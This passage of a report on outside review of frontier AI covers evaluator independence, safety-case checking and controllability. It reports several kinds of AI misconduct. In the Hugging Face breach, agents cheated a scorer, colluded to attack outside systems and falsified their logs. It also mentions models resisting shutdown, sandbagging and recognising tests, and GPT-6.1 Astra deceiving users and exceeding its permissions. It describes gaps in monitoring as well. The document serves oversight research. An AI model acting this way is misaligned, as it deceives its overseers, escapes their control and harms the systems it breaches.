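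OpenAI supplies the tools and computing power for Apollo's and Transluce's tests. Its relationship with Goodfire is even closer. Thezvi thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused, which is some evidence of its independence.

None of this shows that an evaluator has softened a finding. METR and Redwood publicly reported serious flaws in OpenAI's monitoring even though METR depends on OpenAI for access. The pressure is more likely to affect what evaluators agree to examine. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and he wants laws that require outside evaluation and specify how extensive it must be. Under such laws, a developer could still replace an evaluator it disliked, but it could not go without one or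 limit the work to a few convenient tests.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, which examined the breach from outside.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI had accused him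 of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned that employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could now expect the same treatment.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote of "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the researchers had published, and denied firing them for raising safety concerns. Their statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, also said the company remained committed to embedding outside assessors. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the alleged breach involved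 sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond that.

Outsiders cannot tell from these statements which account is right. OpenAI has not described the further breach, and the researchers cannot prove what its managers were thinking. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the next month, but it was narrower than the one METR had proposed. thezvi reports that all three researchers regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

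The dismissals could weaken embedded evaluation even if OpenAI was justified. Evaluators need employees to tell them which records matter and what the evaluators have overlooked. An engineer who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs after working with outsiders, and does not know which rule they broke, may say as little as possible. Written rules about what staff may tell an evaluator would help, especially if someone outside the company could settle disputes about them. The announcement of the four agreements includes procedures for disputes, but a legal right to speak to an evaluator would protect employees better than a company's own process.

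### What an international panel could still add

Even if only insiders can examine the systems and only governments can compel disclosure, someone would still have to interpret the results. Two developers might each announce that evaluators had found no attempt by a model to evade monitoring. The evaluators at one company may have searched all the records from six months of internal use, while those at the other read a small sample that the company chose. A minister who did not know this would give the two announcements equal weight.

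A panel could publish a comparison showing what each evaluator examined, how long it had, what the company refused to provide and whether the evaluator could disclose redactions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, has already done some of this in *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which sets out evaluators' access, the scope of their work and their freedom to publish. In one arrangement, the evaluators could publish independently after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their work, and the company also wrote its own summary of their findings. The UN Panel could make such a comparison from public documents without a new mandate, and governments that distrust an advocacy group might take the panel's version more seriously.

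The need is greatest for comparisons between countries. METR's list of its evaluations includes twelve done in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic and three, all of Chinese models, done without the developer's involvement. Evaluators can work inside a company only if it invites them, and a Chinese developer is unlikely to let an American nonprofit read its code, or the reverse. Each country might therefore produce reviews that the other does not believe. A panel with members from both could agree on the minimum conditions for a credible review, such as enough time and the right to disclose redactions, and report which reviews met them without needing to see either country's secrets.

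A panel would also help states without a national AI institute. A health ministry in Nairobi considering an American chatbot has no one to tell it whether a report on OpenAI's training methods is relevant to its hospitals. The panel could explain such reports and pass the ministry's questions to the evaluators. Stephen Clare of the International AI Safety Report said at the February discussion that people could once get past a model's safeguards by translating a forbidden question into a language such as Swahili. He said the trick no longer works, but Kenyans have more reason than Californians to want someone to keep testing for it.

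The panel would still depend on the access others had negotiated. If it had reviewed the summer pilot at OpenAI, it would have read the public summary rather than the 61-page report, and it could not have known what OpenAI had removed. A favourable comment from an international body might make such a summary look more thorough than it was. The panel could avoid this by declining to endorse the findings of any review whose authors were not free to disclose redactions. This would also give developers a reason to offer evaluators better terms.

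## What checking a safety case involves

A scientific panel, a regulator and a contracted evaluator would all have to do much the same work to check a safety case. They would first establish exactly which system it covers and finish by stating when their finding stops applying. To illustrate the steps in between, suppose the developer of the imaginary free online model makes a second claim, that the model cannot materially help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack.

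*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue this. It presents the template as a proof of concept and warns that some of the template's claims could be false. Models have become much better at hacking since then, but the template is still a good guide to what a reviewer would have to check.

### The version, the setting and the claim

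A model's name does not identify it well enough for a review. A developer may update a model without renaming it, and the same model can do more with a web browser and a tool for running code than in a plain chat window. The reviewer should therefore record the exact version, its tools, who can use it and whether users can train it further. The method of release matters too. Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer cannot effectively take an open-source model offline, because other people can copy it and pass it on. A safety case for such a model needs more foresight than one for a model that stays on the developer's servers.

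An inability argument has to hold without any safeguards. If the public version of a model refuses to write attack code, that doesn't show the model is unable to write it, so testers need a version that does not refuse. A developer that tested only the public version may have shown that its safeguards work, but not that the model lacks the ability.

The reviewer then has to restate the claim so that evidence could disprove it. The words "materially", "novice" and "serious" would let the developer defend the current version against almost any result. Goemans and colleagues solve this by specifying the attacker, method and target for each attack. In their main example, the model must not help a technical person without security expertise reach the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding or exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure.

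A reviewer could ask our developer to commit to a number for one such attack. The developer might claim that fewer than 1 in 100 technical people with no security training would get into a realistic copy of a water company's network if they spent a week attacking it with the model. If almost nobody succeeds even with the model, the model can't be giving much help. But if ten people out of 300 got in, the developer would plainly be wrong.

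A number suits this narrow claim better than the broad one above it. Goemans and colleagues stated their overall claim without a number, as "no unacceptable cyber risk", because nobody can yet reliably measure an AI system against a numerical limit on risk.

### From the claim to the evidence

No developer can test a model on every possible cyberattack. The template divides attacks into conventional ones, which resemble past attacks, and novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer lists the main possibilities and tests at least the easiest, on the reasoning that a model that cannot help with basic attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. The developer cannot test for attacks nobody has thought of, so it has to watch for them after release, with one plan for revising the safety case and another for taking the model offline quickly.

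For each conventional attack, the developer chooses test tasks to represent it. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to reach hidden text. The developer sets a pass mark by finding out how well people of different skill levels do without the model.

The reviewer can now list the steps that must all hold for the claim to be true, with the evidence and a possible defeater for each. Most of the entries below come from the template.

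| Step that must hold | Evidence the developer could offer | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen attacks include the easiest serious ones | Research on threats, and expert advice | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
| The test tasks predict success in a real attack | Experiments with people, and expert judgement | The testers chose tasks that the model does badly on |
| The pass mark separates a novice from a trained beginner | Scores of both groups without the model | Volunteers in a study try less hard than criminals |
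| The testers brought out the model's full ability | Records of the prompts, tools and extra training they tried | Attackers have better tools or data, or the model held back |
| The model scored below the pass mark | Logs of every run | Software crashed and the testers counted it as the model's failure |

Developers usually have plenty of evidence for the last step, because they are used to running tests. The second step is often weaker. It replaces a claim about a water company's network with a claim about an exercise, which is sound only if the exercise is enough like the network. Every such argument also depends on the list of steps being complete. The template offers no evidence for its assumption that it names all the main ways testers could underestimate a model.

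### Looking for defeaters and repeating tests

Once a possible defeater has been identified, someone has to check whether it applies. To check the fourth step in the table, a reviewer would read the testers' records to see whether they had tried many different prompts, connected the model to the tools that attackers use and trained it further on examples of successful attacks. Goemans and colleagues think the most demanding tests should ideally continue until no known method would predictably improve the model's performance by much.

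The extra training also helps to detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly. A model trained on worked solutions would be less able to keep failing similar tasks. But the check can miss a hidden ability if the solutions are a poor guide to how that model works best. A reviewer today can't assume, as Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024, that the best models are very unlikely to be capable of this kind of deception.

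Reviewers rarely have time to repeat every test, so they should begin with those where a different result would change the conclusion. The developer may not have identified these tests. METR criticized this omission in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and asked Anthropic to specify which evidence was critical. For the cyber claim, the most useful check would probably be to test the model with the reviewers' own tools on exercises the developer has never seen.

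The reviewer also needs to know whether the developer's records are complete. Anthropic's search for break-ins by its Claude models had found three by July 2026, but it missed a set of records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company found these records in August while assembling material for an outside review by METR, and that they contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A much wider search, of roughly 481 million records, found no other case as serious.

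### How much doubt remains

Suppose that 300 people try to break into the copy of the water company's network with the model's help, and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.01

If the true break-in rate were above about 1%, a test like this would find no break-ins less than one time in 20. The result therefore just about supports the developer's claim of fewer than 1 in 100. A single break-in would raise the upper bound on the rate to about 1.6%, and the result would no longer support the claim.

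A rate of 1% may not be very reassuring, because it would mean 100 break-ins if 10,000 novices tried. When there are no break-ins, the upper bound on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so supporting a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a break-in. At a week each, that is nearly 600 years of people's time. Automated tests take far less time, but the developer would have to show that the tests predict what people could do with the model.

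The calculation also requires the trials to be independent. If the developer ran ten exercises 30 times each, it would have 300 results but much less information than 300 different exercises would give, because the model may fail every run of one exercise for the same reason.

The rest of the argument adds more doubt. Suppose the reviewer is 95% confident in each of the five steps in the table. If the doubts about them are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Even if the doubts are related, the chance cannot fall below 75%, because five 5% chances of error add up to at most 25%. The reviewer would need 99% confidence in every step to be at least 95% confident in the whole argument, however the doubts are related.

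A safety case can look solid at every step and still leave a good deal of doubt overall, here a 23% chance that the argument fails. The model may be safe even if the argument fails, so this is not the chance that the model is dangerous. Goemans and colleagues treated each claim as simply true or false, and suggested that later researchers assign each one a probability.

Neither figure accounts for differences between the test and real use. The 300 trials measure how often these participants broke into this network within a week. Real attackers may spend months trying and may run the model with better supporting software, and the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. If the test is unlike real attacks, running 30,000 trials would make the measurement more precise but would not correct for the differences.

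The five-step calculation addresses this only through the reviewer's opinion. Its second step is that the test tasks predict real success, and the 95% for that step does not come from counting trials. The calculation also omits any step the reviewer has forgotten. The published finding should therefore give the test result and the judgement about realism separately, so that readers do not mistake one for the other.

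### When the finding lapses

A finding about the cyber claim should also lapse if someone publishes a technique that makes the model much better at hacking, or if a novice uses the model in a real attack, even when the model, its tools and its setting have not changed. A fixed end date would cover changes that nobody notices. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety-case methods for AI, describes a safety case in other industries as a document that engineers begin at the start of development and maintain until they take the system out of service.

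Some conditions concern people outside the company. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 listed the assumptions that had to stay true for its conclusions to apply to later models. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR asked for one more: that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model on a large scale, since such a developer might have weaker safeguards. A reviewer who adds a condition like this should also ask who would notice if it stopped being true.

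Somebody then has to act on the lapse. Goemans and colleagues name two possible defeaters. Harm could happen faster than the developer's monitoring can detect it, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. A reviewer could ask the developer to rehearse taking the model offline and to say who can order the shutdown.

### Why inability arguments have weakened

When the template appeared in 2024, developers relied mostly on inability arguments, stated or not. That was reasonable when models failed most of the relevant tests. In 2025 Anthropic could still say that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on unsupervised work lasting more than tens of minutes, and METR agreed that it was unreliable at such tasks. By February 2026 Anthropic's models had done so well on most of its tests of autonomous ability that the tests could no longer rule out dangerous abilities. Anthropic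 relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

The four break-ins by Anthropic's models make the cyber version of the inability argument especially hard to defend for the best models. The models got into real systems while running without their usual safeguards, as a test of inability requires. Professionals had set up the tests, so the break-ins do not prove that a novice could have directed the same attacks. But a developer whose model has done this can hardly base a safety case on the model's inability to hack.

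Faster progress also reduces how long a successful inability argument stays valid. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. If a developer set a margin to cover a year of improvement at the old pace, it could last only six months at the new one. Inability arguments remain useful for small models and for harms that are still far beyond what any model can do.

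A developer that can no longer claim its model is unable to help with an attack may argue instead that its safeguards would prevent this. In the cyber example, the model might refuse dangerous requests, a filter might block harmful answers and staff might close suspicious accounts. Checking this argument takes people who are good at getting round such safeguards. They might disguise a request as schoolwork or divide an attack among several accounts, and record how often and how quickly the developer catches them.

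Reviewers should also ask how much of the system's use the safeguards cover. In its 2026 review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR suggested expanding the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 10% to nearly 100%. If a monitor checks a random 10% of sessions, it will miss an attack that takes a single session at least 90% of the time, however good the monitor is.

The developer may instead argue that the model is trustworthy, meaning that it could do harm but would consistently choose not to. This argument matters most when the danger comes from the model's own conduct rather than from a criminal using it. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence if the model can tell it is being tested, so the reviewer has to know how the developer trained the model and whether the training might have taught it to hide bad behaviour. Whether anyone can settle this for the most capable systems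 is a large part of the problem of controllability.

Real safety cases mix these arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that harm from several other kinds of misalignment is likely to be mitigated. A reviewer should check whether one fault could defeat several arguments at once. METR found this problem in the Opus 4.6 report, where Anthropic's case against three of the eight routes to catastrophe relied on the same assessment of the model's behaviour, which METR thought was not sensitive enough.

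### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports are probably the closest thing to published safety cases for advanced AI, and METR has reviewed several of them. The first two concerned sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

The 2025 review took almost ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October. METR read the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, a draft critique by a team inside Anthropic and sample data from earlier tests. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that the company knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning would look misleadingly innocent. METR got permission to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had interviewed only one by the time it finished. The review of the Opus 4.6 report took three weeks, from 11 February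 to 4 March 2026, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for it.

Both times METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed parts of the argument. In 2025 Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide a harmful plan during complex work, partly because it would have to work through the plan in the reasoning it writes before answering. METR replied that a model might learn not to mention such aims without ever writing down a decision to conceal them.

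In 2026 METR objected that Opus 4.6 might recognise Anthropic's tests as artificial, and that the company had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. METR had also seen the model cheat on tasks, including in more than 10% of runs on one set of long programming tasks. That was probably over twice its predecessor's rate, although METR cautions that the comparison was not rigorous. METR was "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the assessment.

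METR's questions sometimes changed what Anthropic believed about its models. In 2025 the company first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on Opus 4's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for suspicious reasoning may learn to hide it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR's list of issues fell from 23 in an earlier draft to 12 in the final version.

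After Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones from its review. It published its reviews of both versions and recommends reading the review of the original (METR, 2026). Publishing both is a good practice for a panel to copy, because a reader who saw only the second review would not know how much Anthropic had corrected in response to the first.

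The third review, from 6 March to 27 April 2026, concerned whether Opus 4.6 could automate scientific research, particularly AI research. Anthropic's main evidence was the survey of 16 employees. The most important survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero, so the survey could not show that the chance was very low. Anthropic also reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. According to METR (2026), this claim counted one missing response as a negative one, and METR expected Anthropic to correct it.

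METR concluded that the evidence in this report was inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR's review of the sabotage report had also given some weight to several weeks of public use without a major incident.

The fourth break-in shows why a reviewer should be careful with that kind of evidence. An early version of Opus 4.6 entered a real organisation's system in January, and Anthropic did not find out until August, well after METR had finished both reviews. METR's statements were still correct, because the break-in happened during a test and not in public use, but a serious incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. In 2025 METR had recommended that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents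 and share them with reviewers, because arguments from an absence of incidents depend on that work.

Access has varied considerably between reviews. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. For the section on automated research in the same report, METR had about 11 weeks with internal data and could interview staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found the risk of catastrophe low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR needed a lot of internal evidence to question the company's judgement on a point like this.

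### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod inquiry

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice supporting evidence and overlook the rest. Some critics think safety cases make this confirmation bias worse, because they are written to argue for one conclusion. Their standard example is RAF Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 when leaking fuel met an exposed hot pipe. All 14 people on board died, the largest loss of British service personnel in one incident since the Falklands War (Haddon-Cave, 2013, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*).

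BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up a safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft, with the company QinetiQ in an independent role, according to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry. The review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The people involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork and missed the main dangers.

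Critics and supporters of safety cases draw different lessons from the Nimrod accident. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it so. It reports that the Nimrod inquiry named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. But in the passage that Aerossurance quotes, the inquiry blamed the poor work on this particular safety case, and found that one prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. In a lecture to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) still said that building a safety case could be rewarding work for people with the right attitude.

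This is only a partial defence of safety cases. Knowing that a good one would have worked helps little if bad ones are common and look much like good ones. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some published objections because they rest on false premises, such as the belief that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry. They also point out that people could ask whether any safety activity works and is worth its cost. An inspector with a checklist can be just as complacent as someone writing a safety case.

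Anthropic's staff survey shows how the bias can arise unintentionally. The survey's introduction described it as one of the company's main inputs for ruling a dangerous level of ability in or out. The heading of the table containing the crucial question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Five of the 16 participants at first gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, and afterwards counted none of them as believing that the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them strongly, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even so, a company that questions only the worrying answers is more likely to find mistakes that make its model look dangerous than mistakes that make it look safe.

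Outside reviewers can correct some of this, as METR did, but the Nimrod safety case also had an independent participant. What reviewers do probably matters more than whether they are outsiders. It would help for one member of the review team to write the strongest argument that the model is dangerous before reading the developer's case, and for the team to ask the developer what result would have changed its mind. If the developer can't name one, it probably wouldn't have treated any test result as evidence against the model.

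Developers can help by publishing their doubts. Anthropic's August report has a section on limitations, including the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than the company believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Such a review may catch errors, but it can't replace one by a reviewer with no connection to the company.

### The skills and access a review team needs

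To check the cyber claim, a team would need people who break into computer systems professionally, since they can tell whether an exercise resembles a real attack. It would also need machine-learning engineers who can bring out a model's full ability, including by training it further. Someone with experience of experiments on people should check the trials with novices, and a statistician should check which conclusions the results can support. The team would also need someone used to spotting what safety arguments leave out. It would have to consult a national cybersecurity agency too, because some attack methods are secret.

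Few organisations have all the experts needed to check a safety case. METR, one of the most experienced evaluators, did not investigate in depth whether AI research is likely to become automated before other dangerous kinds of research, because it lacked expertise in fields such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. A team equipped to review one kind of harm may therefore be of little use for another.

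The team should have the unredacted safety case and the exact version of the model that the case covers, with refusals turned off and permission to train the model further. It should see the model's full written reasoning, because a summary could leave out the suspicious parts. It also needs the logs of every test, including tests the developer abandoned, and a way to talk to employees without their managers choosing whom it meets.

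Some evaluators now have much of this access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. A team with only the documents and logs could check the developer's reasoning and arithmetic, and might find missing records. But it would have to trust the developer's claim that the testers had brought out the model's full ability, and the inability argument fails if they had not.

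## Whether a developer can show that its system is controllable

A developer that can no longer claim its model is too weak to do harm may instead claim that people can keep it under control. Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to fix faults in its appointment-booking software. The agent is allowed to read and change that software and run tests on a copy, but not to open patients' records, contact computers outside the hospital or switch off the logs. The developer's controllability case has to show that people can hold the agent to these limits even though it is skilled enough to break them.

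### The four parts of the claim

No single test could settle a claim this broad, so a reviewer would divide it into four claims with different evidence for each.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stays within its authorised scope | Records of long, realistic jobs, including attempts to tempt it out of bounds | It opened a patient's record to finish a job sooner |
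| People notice when it does not | Trials in which testers plant departures without warning the monitoring staff | An alert that came days late, or logs that the agent had altered |
| People can stop it in time | Unannounced shutdown drills, timed from the first forbidden act | Programs that the agent started and that keep running without it |
| People can correct its behaviour afterwards | Good results on new tests that differ from the retraining material | The same fault returns in another form or in the next model |

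The first claim can rest on how the agent behaves or on barriers that restrict it. If the booking software runs on a machine with no connection to the patients' records, the agent cannot open them, whatever it is inclined to do, unless it can break the barrier. A reviewer needs to know which the developer is relying on, because training records and behavioural tests are evidence about the agent's behaviour, but only serious attempts to break out are evidence about a barrier.

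People have to detect a departure, decide what to do and act before the agent does serious harm. OpenAI adopted some time limits in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. In the most serious cases, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A system called Control Room then cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds, according to Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026).

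The whole process could therefore take about an hour. That would be quick enough to interrupt an attack that takes days to prepare, but an agent could delete a hospital's bookings much faster. A developer who claims that people can stop an agent "in time" should specify which harms they could prevent.

OpenAI's Control Room blocks all requests for model output if it breaks down, which any reviewer would welcome. But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has published no independent test results for it, and no figures on how often staff have used it or how many false alarms have stopped a job. A research job may also keep running after Control Room has cut off its access to the model.

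Correction takes longest to check, because a reviewer can confirm within a day that the developer retrained the model, but only later work will show whether the fault has gone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed, while a few employees were using it, in ways the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. This procedure is sensible, but tests based on past failures are a poor guide to whether the model will fail in other ways.

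Developers usually argue that several imperfect protections add up to a good one. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), for example, describes four layers of protection. Suppose the barriers around the hospital's agent fail in one job in 100 and the monitors miss one escape in 100. If the two failures are unrelated, an unnoticed escape happens once in 10,000 jobs. But an agent that can break a barrier may also be able to alter the records the monitors read. In the worst case, the monitors miss every escape, and an unnoticed escape happens once in 100 jobs. A reviewer should therefore ask for tests of the layers together, against an agent that is trying to defeat all of them.

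### Why control is harder to show than inability

A controllability case has to cover what a capable model will do, including in situations that no tester has created. This is harder to test directly than an inability argument, which concerns the most that a model can do. If testers give an agent chances to break in and it declines, they learn only that it declined on those occasions.

The agent may also have declined because it recognised the test. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported in July 2026 that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests, and that some systems in laboratories had violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. Shutdown drills therefore have the same weakness as tests of conduct, since an agent that recognises a drill may cooperate with it but resist a real shutdown. Testers can compare an agent's conduct in tests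 with records of its ordinary work, but a model that nobody has used yet has no such records.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors read it for signs of trouble. OpenAI calls a model "monitorable" to the extent that monitors can reliably detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions. A model that writes that it intends to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. But written reasoning may leave out what produced the behaviour. A reviewer can count how often the reasoning revealed a fault already found by other means, but has no way to count faults that left no trace in either the reasoning or the actions.

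Tests can also miss rare failures. An agent that leaves its scope once in 10,000 jobs would probably complete a 1,000-job test without doing so. The average failure rate can be misleading too, because one agent leaving its scope can lead others to do the same.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two METR employees and a third person from Redwood Research who was under contract to METR. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and agents with those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents ended up on an unauthorised message board, where they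 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

The breach would have disproved the claim that the agents stay within scope. A single agent had set up the main message board, and within a few hours more than 50 others were using it. Of 533 agents already using the board before the attack, more than 90% quickly took part. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the group. If OpenAI had tested the agents one at a time, it could have found very few departures from scope and still not known that hundreds would follow one another into an attack. The UN Panel had warned on 1 July, a week before the message board appeared, that interactions between agents might create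 new risks.

OpenAI later said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that on 26 June a model gained administrator rights over an internal system for the first time. If nobody at OpenAI noticed these events at the time, a reviewer would have had to reject the claim about noticing. If somebody did, the reviewer would have had to reject the claim about stopping, because the company still failed to prevent the July attack.

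Some agents also falsified parts of their own activity records. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in about 7% of the records they examined. All the cases they saw were small trials, and where the agents explained themselves, their stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people. But the researchers could not rule out larger falsifications that were harder to detect. A monitoring system that relies on such records needs copies that the agent cannot reach.

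Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. OpenAI has said that the agents compromised more of its own systems after that date. Some agents had also left behind programs that sent information to the others after their own runs had ended, so cutting off a model's output would not necessarily have stopped everything it had started.

An outside reviewer who had read the training records in June might well have found the message boards. That would have been enough to reject a claim that the agents stayed within scope, though the reviewer could hardly have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular. A reviewer with only published documents would have had little beyond the UN Panel's general warning.

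Even when outside investigators have access to the records, analyzing them is hard. The METR team planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, because the first sets of data were incomplete. Each return visit substantially changed the team's understanding. The team had about 1,300 very long records and gave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. One automated search missed falsified records that the team had found in other ways. The team could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers.

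The investigation also provides little evidence about correction. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would succeed. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. It wants independent researchers to lead or review future investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models and analyse their training data. A reviewer would need the same access to judge whether a developer had corrected the cause of an incident or only its most visible effects.

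### Whether monitoring has improved since July

The agents in July discussed cheating at length in their written reasoning. The METR team saw no sign that they were trying to disguise this reasoning, even when they tried to falsify their actions, so a monitor reading it at the time would have had a lot to report.

OpenAI has since tested its expanded monitoring on recordings of the incident. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI designed the system after the incident and agents in a recording cannot change their behaviour in response to a new monitor.

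A real escape on 20 September was a better test, because a model in training got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached the internet. OpenAI had again failed to keep a model within its permitted scope, but this time it noticed. The monitoring system flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Outsiders have only the company's word for these times, and one detected escape cannot show how many the system misses.

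OpenAI has found that its models become harder to monitor as their capabilities grow, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). If that trend holds, GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI began releasing in September, would be harder to monitor than its predecessors.

This would undermine the claim about noticing even if no incident occurred. It would also weaken the evidence that the agent stays in scope, because developers use written reasoning to learn why a model behaved well. The developer might reply that other monitors compensate. OpenAI also runs programs that check a model's internal activity at every step of its output. It estimates that its monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. A reviewer would want evidence that the programs that check internal activity still catch faults when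 the written reasoning does not reveal them.

Outsiders could not have measured such a decline from published documents. A reviewer with access could produce the same known faults in the old model and the new one and compare how many the monitors caught in each. The reviewer would need the full reasoning of both models, and the developer would have to keep the old model available.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

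In September OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

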